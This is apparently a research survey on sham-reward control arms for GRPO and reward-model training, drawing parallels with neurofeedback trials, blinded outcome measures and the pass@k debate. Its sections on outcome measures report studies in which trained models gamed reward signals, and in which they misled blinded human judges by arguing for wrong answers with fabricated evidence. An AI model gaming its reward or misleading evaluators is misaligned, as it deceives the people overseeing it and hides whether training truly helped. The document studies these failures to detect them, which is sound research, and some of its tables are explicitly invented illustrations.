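Suppose a reward model gives one answer in a group of eight a score of 1 and the other seven a score of 0. Under GRPO, the answer that scored 1 then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. Coin flips usually reward about half the group, and an even split gives advantages of +1 and −1. The active arm also skips prompts whose answers all earn the same reward. Coin flips would produce updates on nearly all of those prompts, because eight flips all match on only one prompt in 128 on average.

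Shuffled scores avoid both problems. The reward model scores the sham copy's answers, and the software then randomly reassigns those scores among the answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers score 3, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 1, so with real rewards the top-scoring answer gets +2 (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). With shuffled rewards it gets +2 a quarter of the time, 0 a quarter of the time and −1 half the time, for an average of zero.

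The sham arm should allow an answer to keep its own score. Otherwise, the best answer could get only 0 or −1, averaging −2/3, and the sham arm would weakly train the model to write worse answers.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a related control for a method that scores each step of an answer. The researchers compared the update that the step scores added with an independent estimate of the update that would raise accuracy. The similarity was 0.84 for the real scores and −0.01 for scores shuffled within each answer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Shuffling destroyed the useful information, as intended. But when the real step scores had a large weight in training, the model lost 12.4 points of accuracy even though the updates still pointed the right way. Checking the direction of the updates therefore can't replace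 training and testing both arms.

In a yoked arm, the sham copy receives the active copy's scores. If the active copy's third answer to a prompt scored 2.4, the sham copy's third answer also gets 2.4, regardless of its content. This preserves the full sequence of the active copy's rewards, including any change in their spread as it learns. Shuffling preserves only the spread of the sham copy's own scores, which may come to differ from the active copy's. But the two copies start out identical, so if they also use the same random numbers to pick their words, they will write the same answers and the sham copy will get real feedback at first.

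In all three designs, the experimenters must decide whether to replace the other parts of the reward too, such as the KL penalty and any length penalty. If the software replaces only the reward model's score, these penalties still respond to what the sham copy writes, much as the sham display in the trial by Arnold and colleagues still responded to the children's muscles. Keeping the penalties real in both arms is probably better, because the arms then differ only in the reward model's score. But the sham copy may learn something from the penalties, such as to write shorter answers.

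Researchers can't weaken a sham by shrinking its rewards, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which scales them back up. Wang (2026) observed this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, where language-model agents earned a small bonus for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus could supply most of the variation in reward, and GRPO scaled it up to full strength. The agents became excellent at predicting but stopped finishing their tasks. Removing the division helped, but cutting the bonus to a tenth didn't.

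In other runs, Wang's agents learned to predict their next observation through a separate training objective, with no bonus, and the content of the predictions evidently wasn't what helped. Agents given the real observations as targets completed 68.6% of a set of simulated household tasks. Placebo targets, such as shuffled observations and random tokens, gave an average of 78.8% with the same random seed, and a placebo also scored higher with a second seed. Without the placebos, the predictions would have looked useful, because a control that used the same amount of computing without targets reached 48.6%. These placebos replaced prediction targets, not rewards, but researchers could compare a reward model with several degrees of sham in the same way.

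### Sham rewards that a model can learn to earn

Updates based on coin flips, shuffled scores or yoked scores have no consistent direction and largely cancel out, so a sham copy will tend to stay closer to its starting point than an active copy given the same number of updates. If any consistent training on these prompts would teach the model to finish its answers properly, a shuffled arm would understate this non-specific effect, and some of it would be wrongly attributed to the reward model. One remedy is to add a second sham arm that consistently rewards something other than quality.

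The sham arm could reward a surface feature such as length, the number of bullet points or a confident tone. The neurofeedback counterpart is feedback on muscle tension, because both train a suspected contaminant of the proxy signal. If copies trained on length do as well on an independent outcome as copies trained on the reward model, the reward model has added no detectable benefit beyond that of training on length.

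Length is much easier to learn than quality, so the comparison is uneven. Neurofeedback researchers face the same problem when they choose a control brain region, and Sorger and colleagues advise also matching its signal quality to the target region's. A better-matched control for a language model would be a second reward model of the same size, trained on the same number of comparisons to score an unrelated preference, such as formal over informal wording.

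A developer can also reward the opposite preference by reversing the sign of every score. Under the standard formula for preferences, this is the same as swapping the winner and loser in every comparison, so it doesn't require a second reward model. If the independent outcome improves whichever preference the developer rewards, the preference can't be the main reason. Shao and colleagues saw something close to this when rewarding a common wrong answer raised Qwen's score almost as much as rewarding right answers.

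The reverse result is less informative. A reward model's lowest scores probably go to nonsense, and a copy that learns to write nonsense will do badly on any test. A wide gap between the two directions may therefore show only that one copy has broken down. A small amount of training and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model would make the test fairer. The ethical problem does not arise here, because a developer can delete a copy that training has made worse.

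| Sham reward | What it holds constant, besides prompts, algorithm and number of updates | What it leaves different | Neurofeedback counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Little else | Sizes and frequency of rewards, consistent direction | Artificial sham feedback |
| Real scores, shuffled within each prompt | The set of scores for each group of answers | Consistent direction | None in common use |
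| Scores yoked from a twin copy | The active copy's whole sequence of scores | Consistent direction | Yoked feedback |
| A surface feature only | A reward that the model can learn to earn | Difficulty, pattern of rewards | Feedback on muscle tension |
| The opposite preference | A learnable reward from the same reward model | Difficulty, risk of breakdown | Training in the opposite direction |

Shuffled scores look like the best first choice for most purposes. They are easy to program, match the sizes of the rewards and don't require the two copies to run in sync. Adding a surface-feature arm would address their main weakness.

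### Church's objection to yoked animals

Yoked designs come from animal research, where they have a serious flaw. In the dog experiment that Schulz adapted for language models, pairs of harnessed dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them, by pressing a panel with its head. A day later, the dogs that had controlled their shocks learned to escape new ones by jumping a low barrier, but most of the yoked dogs did not.

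In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church pointed out that the groups in such an experiment can differ even if no animal learns the effect of its own behaviour. The two animals in a pair are not identical, and the outcomes suit the one that produces them. Suppose half of all rats are excitable, meaning frequent feeding makes them press a lever 30 times an hour instead of 10, whether or not pressing brings food. In each pair, one rat's presses bring food to both.

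Among the rats that control the food, the excitable half press, get fed and work up to 30 presses. The other half stay at 10 and earn little food, so this group averages 20. A yoked rat reaches 30 only if both it and its partner are excitable, which happens in a quarter of pairs, so the yoked rats average 15. The rats that control the food press a third more often, although none of them has learned anything about the lever. Testing more pairs would only make researchers more confident in the false conclusion that they had.

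Identical animals would solve only part of the problem, because behaviour also varies from moment to moment. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012) describes early attempts to show that the spinal cord can learn without the brain. Researchers cut rats' spinal cords and shocked one leg whenever it hung low enough to touch a salt solution. The shock made the leg jerk up by reflex. These rats kept the leg out of the solution more than yoked rats did, which looked like learning.

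But a machine with the same reflex would produce the same difference. When a rat is in control, its leg gets a shock as soon as it touches the solution. If the yoked rat's leg drops first, it stays in the solution until the other rat's leg drops too. Grau and colleagues measured how long the leg stayed up each time, because a reflex alone should not give the rats in control an advantage on that measure. This duration increased over the session in the rats in control but not in their yoked partners.

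Researchers can also yoke an animal to itself. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, eight mice received food and occasional shocks for pressing one lever. The researchers recorded when each mouse was shocked and replayed that schedule to the same mouse while it used a second lever, where pressing did not affect the shocks. This removes differences between individuals, but each mouse comes to the second lever with experience of the first.

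Two copies of a language model can both start fresh with exactly the same weights. If Church's rats came in identical pairs, both members of a pair would be excitable or neither would be, and both groups would average 20 presses. Schulz argues that the chance events of training, unlike differences between individuals, favour neither copy systematically. That answers the objection about individuals. The rats' legs are a reason for some caution about the rest, because the two copies soon start to write different answers, and the active copy's rewards always fit its own. Training both copies on the same answers removes that difference, and Schulz did this in a second experiment.

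### Twin copies in a button game

In the first experiment, copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which they answered A or B twice. Schulz had already trained the starting model to answer B and then A. In each pair, that sequence earned the active copy a reward 90% of the time, and any other sequence earned one 10% of the time. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its answers. Both copies received a small penalty for starting with B, which represented the effort of pressing the panel.

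Each copy made 64 updates, with eight plays in each. Over eight pairs, the active copies gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays and the yoked copies in 634. The yoked copies mostly drifted towards answering A twice, which avoided the penalty.

Schulz then trained every copy on a new game with different answer symbols and measured how quickly it learned. Each copy learned four target sequences in separate runs. Averaged over the 32 updates of this second stage, the copies that had controlled their rewards improved by 4.02 points more than their twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), and they were ahead in all eight pairs. Both groups reached the same level after 16 updates, so they differed only in how fast they learned. On two of the targets, the copies that had controlled their rewards started slightly behind but led by about 10 and 12 points after four updates.

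The advantage was 3.02 points when Schulz repeated the experiment from eight newly trained starting models, and 3.90 points with the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

A difference between twins could mean that control helped the active copy or that the lack of it harmed the yoked copy. To find out which, Schulz added reference copies that did no reward learning in the first game and made only a practice update that all the copies shared. The active copies improved by 3.81 points more than the reference copies, and the yoked copies improved by 0.56 points more (interval −0.22 to 1.50). Uninformative rewards therefore did little or no harm to later learning, and most of the active copies' advantage came from control.

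Another set of copies practised the active copies' answers without receiving the rewards for each play, which resembles the mental-rehearsal control in neurofeedback. These copies improved by 3.35 points more than the reference copies, nearly as much as the active copies did, so in this experiment control may have helped mainly by leading the copies to practise a consistent answer.

The second experiment removed that possibility. Schulz wrote all the answers in advance, and both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order. In every update, two of the eight answers were B and then A. The active copy received its two rewards for those answers, while its twin received two rewards for answers picked at random. This is equivalent to shuffling the rewards among answers to the same prompt. The copies then learned a new task with three answers in a row. Over the first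 eight updates, the active copies improved by 8.67 points more than their twins (interval 7.71 to 9.45), and they did better in all 16 pairs.

The results are highly consistent, but they come from very small models playing toy games, with only part of their weights trained. Schulz also leaves open whether the rewards need to depend on the answers or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect. A surface-feature arm could help settle that.

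Neither experiment tested for signal gaming. The rule of the game defined both what earned a reward and what counted as success, so the proxy signal had no separate target state to drift away from. Schulz measured the speed of later learning, not the quality of current answers. A copy that learned to game a reward model would also control its rewards and might well learn its next task faster for that reason, so faster later learning is not evidence that a reward model has improved the answers.

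### Training on length alone

The best-known surface-feature experiment made reward models look surprisingly dispensable. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters in three settings. WebGPT used people's judgements of long answers to questions, Stack used votes on technical answers, and RLCD used computer-generated preferences about conversations. In each setting, one model trained on a reward model and another on length alone. The length reward was

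1 − | length / target length − 1 |

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of exactly that length scored 1, and answers of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5. Simulated judges built from commercial language models compared each model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Source of the answers | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
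| Trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Trained on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Length alone recovered three-quarters of the gain on WebGPT and all of it in the other two settings. With 500 prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the small differences between the first two rows mean little.

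Singhal and colleagues warn that the judges may favour long answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight answers from the model before length training did worse on WebGPT and RLCD than answers from the length-trained models, which were shorter on average. Training on length must have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. If so, part of the gain was a non-specific effect that a control with shuffled scores would not detect.

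The reward models had also learned a good deal about length. On WebGPT, the reward model predicted people's choices 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%.

These models are now very old, so the result may not apply to current reward models. Developers still guard against length, though. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, combines a modern reward model with a penalty proportional to an answer's length. When Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty in 2023, training failed to raise the reward in two of their three settings, so this safeguard seems to have become more practical. A penalty discourages long answers, but it can't show how much of a model's improvement length alone would have produced, which a length-only arm measures.

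### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer wants to know whether training on a reward model makes a language model better at drafting project plans. The proxy signal is the average reward-model score on new prompts. The outcome is the share of plans that pass an independent check not used in training. Choosing that check is a separate problem, but it should at least leave room for improvement. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) used two language-model judges that already gave the untrained model over 95% on programming tasks, so neither could have measured a gain of more than about 4.5 points.

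The developer first writes down the hypotheses, the three doses (200, 800 and 2,000 updates) and the smallest worthwhile gain, say 2 points. Singh and colleagues did much the same in a project with 1,668 training runs. They also used the first measurement at or after a fixed budget instead of picking the saved copy that looked best.

The next step is to run eight pairs of training runs. In each pair, an active copy trains on real scores and a sham copy on shuffled ones, with the same prompts in the same order. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) is a partial precedent. In that study, researchers trained two copies that differed only in the answer key used to compute rewards, then tested both on 50 physician-labelled cases. One pair would not be enough because gains can vary with the random seed alone. Fetanat trained two models that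 differed only in their seed, and their gains were 0.48 and 1.43 points when scored by the weaker judge.

The developer should also tune both arms with equal effort. Singh and colleagues found that a better choice of training problems raised accuracy by up to 1.7 points, and that choosing at random from the same candidates did not reproduce the gain. But the ordinary method came within half a point of the new one once they doubled its initial learning rate. A sham arm run on settings chosen to suit the active arm is at a similar disadvantage.

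The table gives invented averages over the eight pairs.

| Updates | Proxy, sham | Proxy, active | Proxy difference | Outcome, sham | Outcome, active | Target difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 43% | 48% | 5 |
| 800 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 44% | 51% | 7 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 44% | 45% | 1 |

After 800 updates, the active copies' pass rate on the check is 11 points higher than the untrained model's. The sham copies gain 4 points without any information about quality, so the real scores added 7. If the target difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 9.5. The whole interval is above the 2 points that the developer cares about, so the reward model has clearly helped. With only three pairs, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 14.5 and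 would include zero.

After 2,000 updates, the active copies still do 5 points better than the untrained model, which a developer without a sham arm might call a success. But the sham copies do 4 points better too. The interval for the 1-point difference runs from −1.5 to 3.5, so it's unclear whether any worthwhile benefit remains. Showing that the difference is smaller than 2 points would take about 27 pairs if the average stayed at 1.

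The change between the last two doses is much clearer. The proxy difference grew by 1.4 while the target difference fell by 6 points. If that fall varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 4, its interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 points. The later updates taught the active copies to raise their scores in ways that made the plans worse, which is signal gaming. The developer should keep the copies from 800 updates and read some of the later plans to see what went wrong.

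If the sham and active copies both rose to 51%, the training would have worked, but the scores would have contributed nothing detectable. If the sham copies fell to 36% while the active copies stayed at 40%, the target difference would be 4 points even though plans had not improved in either arm. The protocol includes the untrained model to catch that case.

The sham comparison tests the information in the scores, so both arms make the same number of updates. It doesn't show whether the reward model is worth the resources it uses. Singh and colleagues found that their step-scoring method led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates but trailed it by 14.3 points when both had generated the same amount of text. A developer choosing between training methods also needs the comparison at equal amounts of generated text.

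The 7-point difference at 800 updates could still come from length. To check, the developer trains eight more copies with a reward based only on length, using the active copies' average length as the target. A score of 42% would suggest that length explains little of the benefit, while 50% would suggest that rewarding length alone works nearly as well as using the reward model.

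## What can serve as a blinded outcome for a trained model?

The protocol in the last section judged project plans with an independent check, so its conclusions were only as good as that check. In a neurofeedback trial, a teacher who doesn't know which children had real feedback is a good judge, because nothing in the training taught the children to impress teachers. Training on a reward model teaches a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Another judge with the same biases will also score them highly, even if it doesn't know which arm they came from. The outcome measure for a trained model must therefore be blind to the arm and make different mistakes from the reward model.

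### Mistakes that the reward and the outcome share

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of the answer's true quality, an error from the preference data, and an error specific to this reward model. The data error might come from raters who preferred confident answers. The model-specific error comes from chance factors such as the random starting weights. The three parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 2, 1 and 1.

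A developer now picks answers that the first reward model scores 4 points above average. On average, 2 of those points come from quality, 1 from error in the training comparisons and 1 from error specific to that model. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons shares the data error but has its own model-specific error, so it scores these answers 3 points above average. Using the second model therefore removes only half of the first model's 2-point overestimate.

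A second reward model does worse as a blinded outcome if the language model can make its answers more confident but not better. Quality then doesn't vary, yet answers that score 2 points above average on the first reward model will average 1 point above on the second, which looks like an improvement. A sham arm doesn't remove this error, because training on shuffled scores doesn't teach the sham copies to sound confident. The whole error therefore stays in the target difference.

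Random mistakes by a judge do much less damage than mistakes that come from sharing the reward model's weaknesses. A judge who gets 20% of verdicts wrong at random will shrink a true difference of 10 points to 6, but won't create a difference where none exists. A careless judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the reward can therefore be more useful than a careful one who shares the reward model's weaknesses.

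New preference data might not solve the problem, since new raters may like confident answers as much as the original raters did. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a reward from an AI judge carries over that judge's blind spots. A model related to the judge would therefore be a poor choice for measuring the outcome.

| Possible outcome | Mistakes it may share with the reward | Main drawback |
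|---|---|---|
| Second reward model, same data | Whatever the raters got wrong | Corrects only accidents of training |
| People with a few minutes per answer | A liking for fluent answers that are hard to check | Training can make answers more convincing |
| Experts with time | Fewer, unless their judgements also trained the reward model | Slow, expensive and inconsistent |
| Automatic tests that training never used | The required answer format, cases nobody thought to test | Only some work has checkable results |
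| Newly written problems | Those of whatever grades them | Scarce, and soon out of date |

### Judges who were blind to the arm and still fooled

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried a general reward model, trained on votes from a website where people compare chatbots, and a task-specific one, trained on judgements of such arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest of about 34 tests for each problem.

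The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 computing students to judge the programs. The judges did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. They had three minutes for a story question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Rise in answers judged correct, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
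|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. They reported that the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more believable evidence. The programs also became harder to read.

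The programming experiment also measured how far the reward and the judges shared mistakes. The judges' verdicts correlated more strongly with the reward (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). The correlation between one judge and another was only slightly higher, at 0.63. When the researchers trained models on correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled the judges far less often.

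The story results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut stories of around 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. A model that couldn't find the right answer, trained with a reward model that couldn't recognise one, could learn little except how to sound persuasive.

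Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, then repeated the training with full stories and a newer Llama model that was allowed to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. This doesn't quite support their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original hacking. Something about the older model or its prompts must have contributed.

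A forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team, who say that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real raters, who have no time to read long documents. The second point is fair for raters, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer.

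The story results are therefore poor evidence about ordinary training on human approval, but better evidence about judges, who had the passage and didn't know which arm an answer came from, yet still accepted more wrong answers after training. The programming result has held up better so far. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. The critics did not rerun that experiment or repeat any of the human judging.

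Judges may also learn to recognise an arm by its style, for example if the trained copies write longer answers. Asking judges to guess the arm, as neurofeedback researchers ask participants to do, would reveal this.

### Experts who maintain the software

People with more time and knowledge should be harder to fool. In open-source software, the natural experts are a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from such projects, uses automatic tests instead of maintainers to judge whether an AI-written change is correct. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the tests with maintainers' judgement.

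METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. Nobody told them who or what had written each change. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

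The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were merely untidy, but others failed to fix the original problem or broke other parts of the software.

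The size of the gap is less certain than METR's margins of error suggest, because METR treated the 68% as exact when calculating them. That figure comes from only 47 human changes, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which alone would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also seemed to widen by about 10 points a year with newer models, as it might if developers were increasingly training for the tests. But the evidence for this trend is weak, and the estimate fell to about 4 points a year when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

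The new study improves on an earlier one in which METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. It still differs from real reviewing, because the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. The models also had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not produce acceptable work.

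The study also has no untrained or sham arm, so it can't show that training caused the gap. It does show what a developer might miss by relying on tests. Suppose 60% of an active copy's changes pass the tests, compared with 40% of a sham copy's. If maintainers accept half of the passing changes from each, the acceptance rates are 30% and 20%, and a 10-point benefit remains. If they accept only a third of the active copy's passing changes but still half of the sham copy's, both rates are 20% and there is no benefit. Maintainers could review a random mixture of changes from both arms, which would take little more work than METR's design.

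### Tests and problems that training never used

A confident tone doesn't affect the results of automatic tests, and they can grade thousands of answers. The simplest precaution is to reward the model for passing some tests and keep the others to measure the outcome. Wen and colleagues did this in their programming experiment, where training rewarded passing the two easiest tests and the researchers measured correctness with the full set. The full set showed no progress, which the two easiest tests alone would have hidden.

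Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from open-source projects often check for one particular solution and so reject valid alternatives. METR found this on only one of the 27 problems where maintainers reviewed changes that had failed, so it may be fairly rare in that benchmark. Overly strict tests would still bias a comparison if training taught the active copies to guess which solution the tests expect.

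The reward and the outcome measure often share the mistake of accepting an answer only in a certain place, so a model can improve on both just by learning where to put it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accepted any answer in a box, wherever it appeared. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) This raised the untrained model's score on every benchmark they tried. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.5% on MATH-500, compared with 49.4% in the random-reward experiments, though other settings differed too. An outcome measure should accept a wider range of answer formats than the reward did.

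A model can't score well on newly written problems by remembering leaked answers. But such problems are scarce, and a new edition of AIME adds only 30. They also don't fix any weaknesses in the grading, since a lucky guess still earns full marks. For the project plans, a developer could combine the options by writing new assignments, checking the plans automatically for errors in dates and costs, and giving a random sample of plans from both arms to experienced managers.

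### New ability or a more reliable old one

Suppose the active copies beat the sham copies on a sound outcome. The gain is real, but it could be elicitation rather than a new ability. Researchers usually investigate this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented test with two problems shows how pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions.

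| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training almost tripled the model's accuracy on the first attempt, but the trained model can never solve problem B, which the untrained model could solve with enough attempts.

In practice, nobody knows p. Researchers collect n answers, count the c that are right, and estimate

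pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 10 answers are right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to argue that training on verifiable rewards produces no new ability. The researchers tested models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher at pass@128 before training than after.

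One of their experiments gives a dose-response curve for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model improved by 16.4 points on the problems it trained on but by only 3.2 on the others. Meanwhile, pass@256 fell by a total of 5.2 points, or about 43 of the 821 test problems. Some of the decline may depend on the algorithm, because a model trained with Reinforce++ instead scored 69.7% at pass@256, slightly above the untrained model.

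Lucky guesses could make an untrained model look more capable than it is, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to some of the hardest problems. The untrained model had solved 25 of the hardest problems in a school mathematics set, and for 24 of them, at least one of its solutions had correct reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems within 1,024 attempts, and the untrained model solved those 19 and four others. By contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model beat the untrained model at every number of attempts.

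### The replies to Yue and colleagues

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group that studied misleading answers, object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k credits right answers even when the reasoning is faulty. They counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its untrained version on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems were newer than the untrained model. The difference was less apparent on easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on one with many physics problems.

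Another language model judged the reasoning, so the judge and the trained model may share mistakes. The judge had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained on verifiable rewards, and may therefore favour the style of reasoning that such training produces. Wen, Liu and colleagues had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand. Repeated checks reduce random mistakes but would not remove a consistent preference for one style.

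They also prove that rewarding right answers makes correct reasoning more common, as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. The proof is sound, but it explains increased reliability better than new ability, because training can only reinforce correct reasoning that the model already produces some of the time.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept that pass@256 often falls but dispute what the fall means. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is right, the model probably succeeds on about one attempt in eight, so its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%,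 while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also followed the problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. After training, the model solved some of these, but it failed a larger number that it had solved before, so the total fell. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256 attempts without any training.

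Their experiments with different training methods avoid part of this difficulty. When they trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on the harder benchmarks. A more practical version, which concentrates on rarely solved problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. On three larger benchmarks, the same method stayed within half a point of the untrained model. The experiments are good evidence that training need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that training greatly extends that range.

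Results from other models in 2026 are mixed. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that a small OLMo model's pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during training and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They argue that the model already knew how to solve these problems. Part of their evidence is that training did not improve its internal ability to tell good reasoning steps from bad ones. But if pass@256 measures what a model can solve, the model could solve more after training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a larger Qwen model's pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 and concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" ability. Those figures equal 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 questions, the fall was a single problem.

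The model's earlier training may explain some of the disagreement. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved mainly pass@1 when the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it had not. The researchers suggest that this earlier training leaves the model less to discover during reinforcement learning.

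### Combining old skills

Several studies look for new ability in combinations of familiar skills. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how small improvements can make long problems solvable. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so pass@256 is below 1%. If training raises the success rate per step to 95% without teaching the model any new kind of step, it succeeds on 7.7% of attempts and pass@256 is practically 100%.

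Experiments on such combinations have had mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on separate mathematical skills and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that wrote programs to simulate bouncing objects improved from near zero to 60–70% on new combinations of familiar features. In both papers, the models almost never solved problems that needed a different kind of solution, though they were small by current standards.

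Most of this evidence is hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what the model saw before reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 conference paper, avoids this problem by training a model from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the earlier version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, likewise conclude that models acquire new skills by combining old ones. This is probably the best evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than elicit existing abilities, although it comes from artificial tasks. Whether a new combination of old steps counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

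With reward models, the outcome is hard to measure. Pass@256 on 500 problems requires 128,000 verdicts, which is feasible for an automatic check but not for a team of experts. Experts could judge eight answers per problem instead, but that would usually miss an ability that shows up once in a hundred attempts. Using the reward model to choose which answers the experts see would save time but would hide good answers that it wrongly scores low.

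## Where does the comparison between neurofeedback and reward models fail?

The case for borrowing sham arms from neurofeedback rests on five premises:

1. The sham arm goes through everything that could change the outcome except contingent feedback, so subtracting its change leaves the effect of the feedback.
2. The average difference between the arms on the target state shows whether the trainees improved or only gamed the signal.
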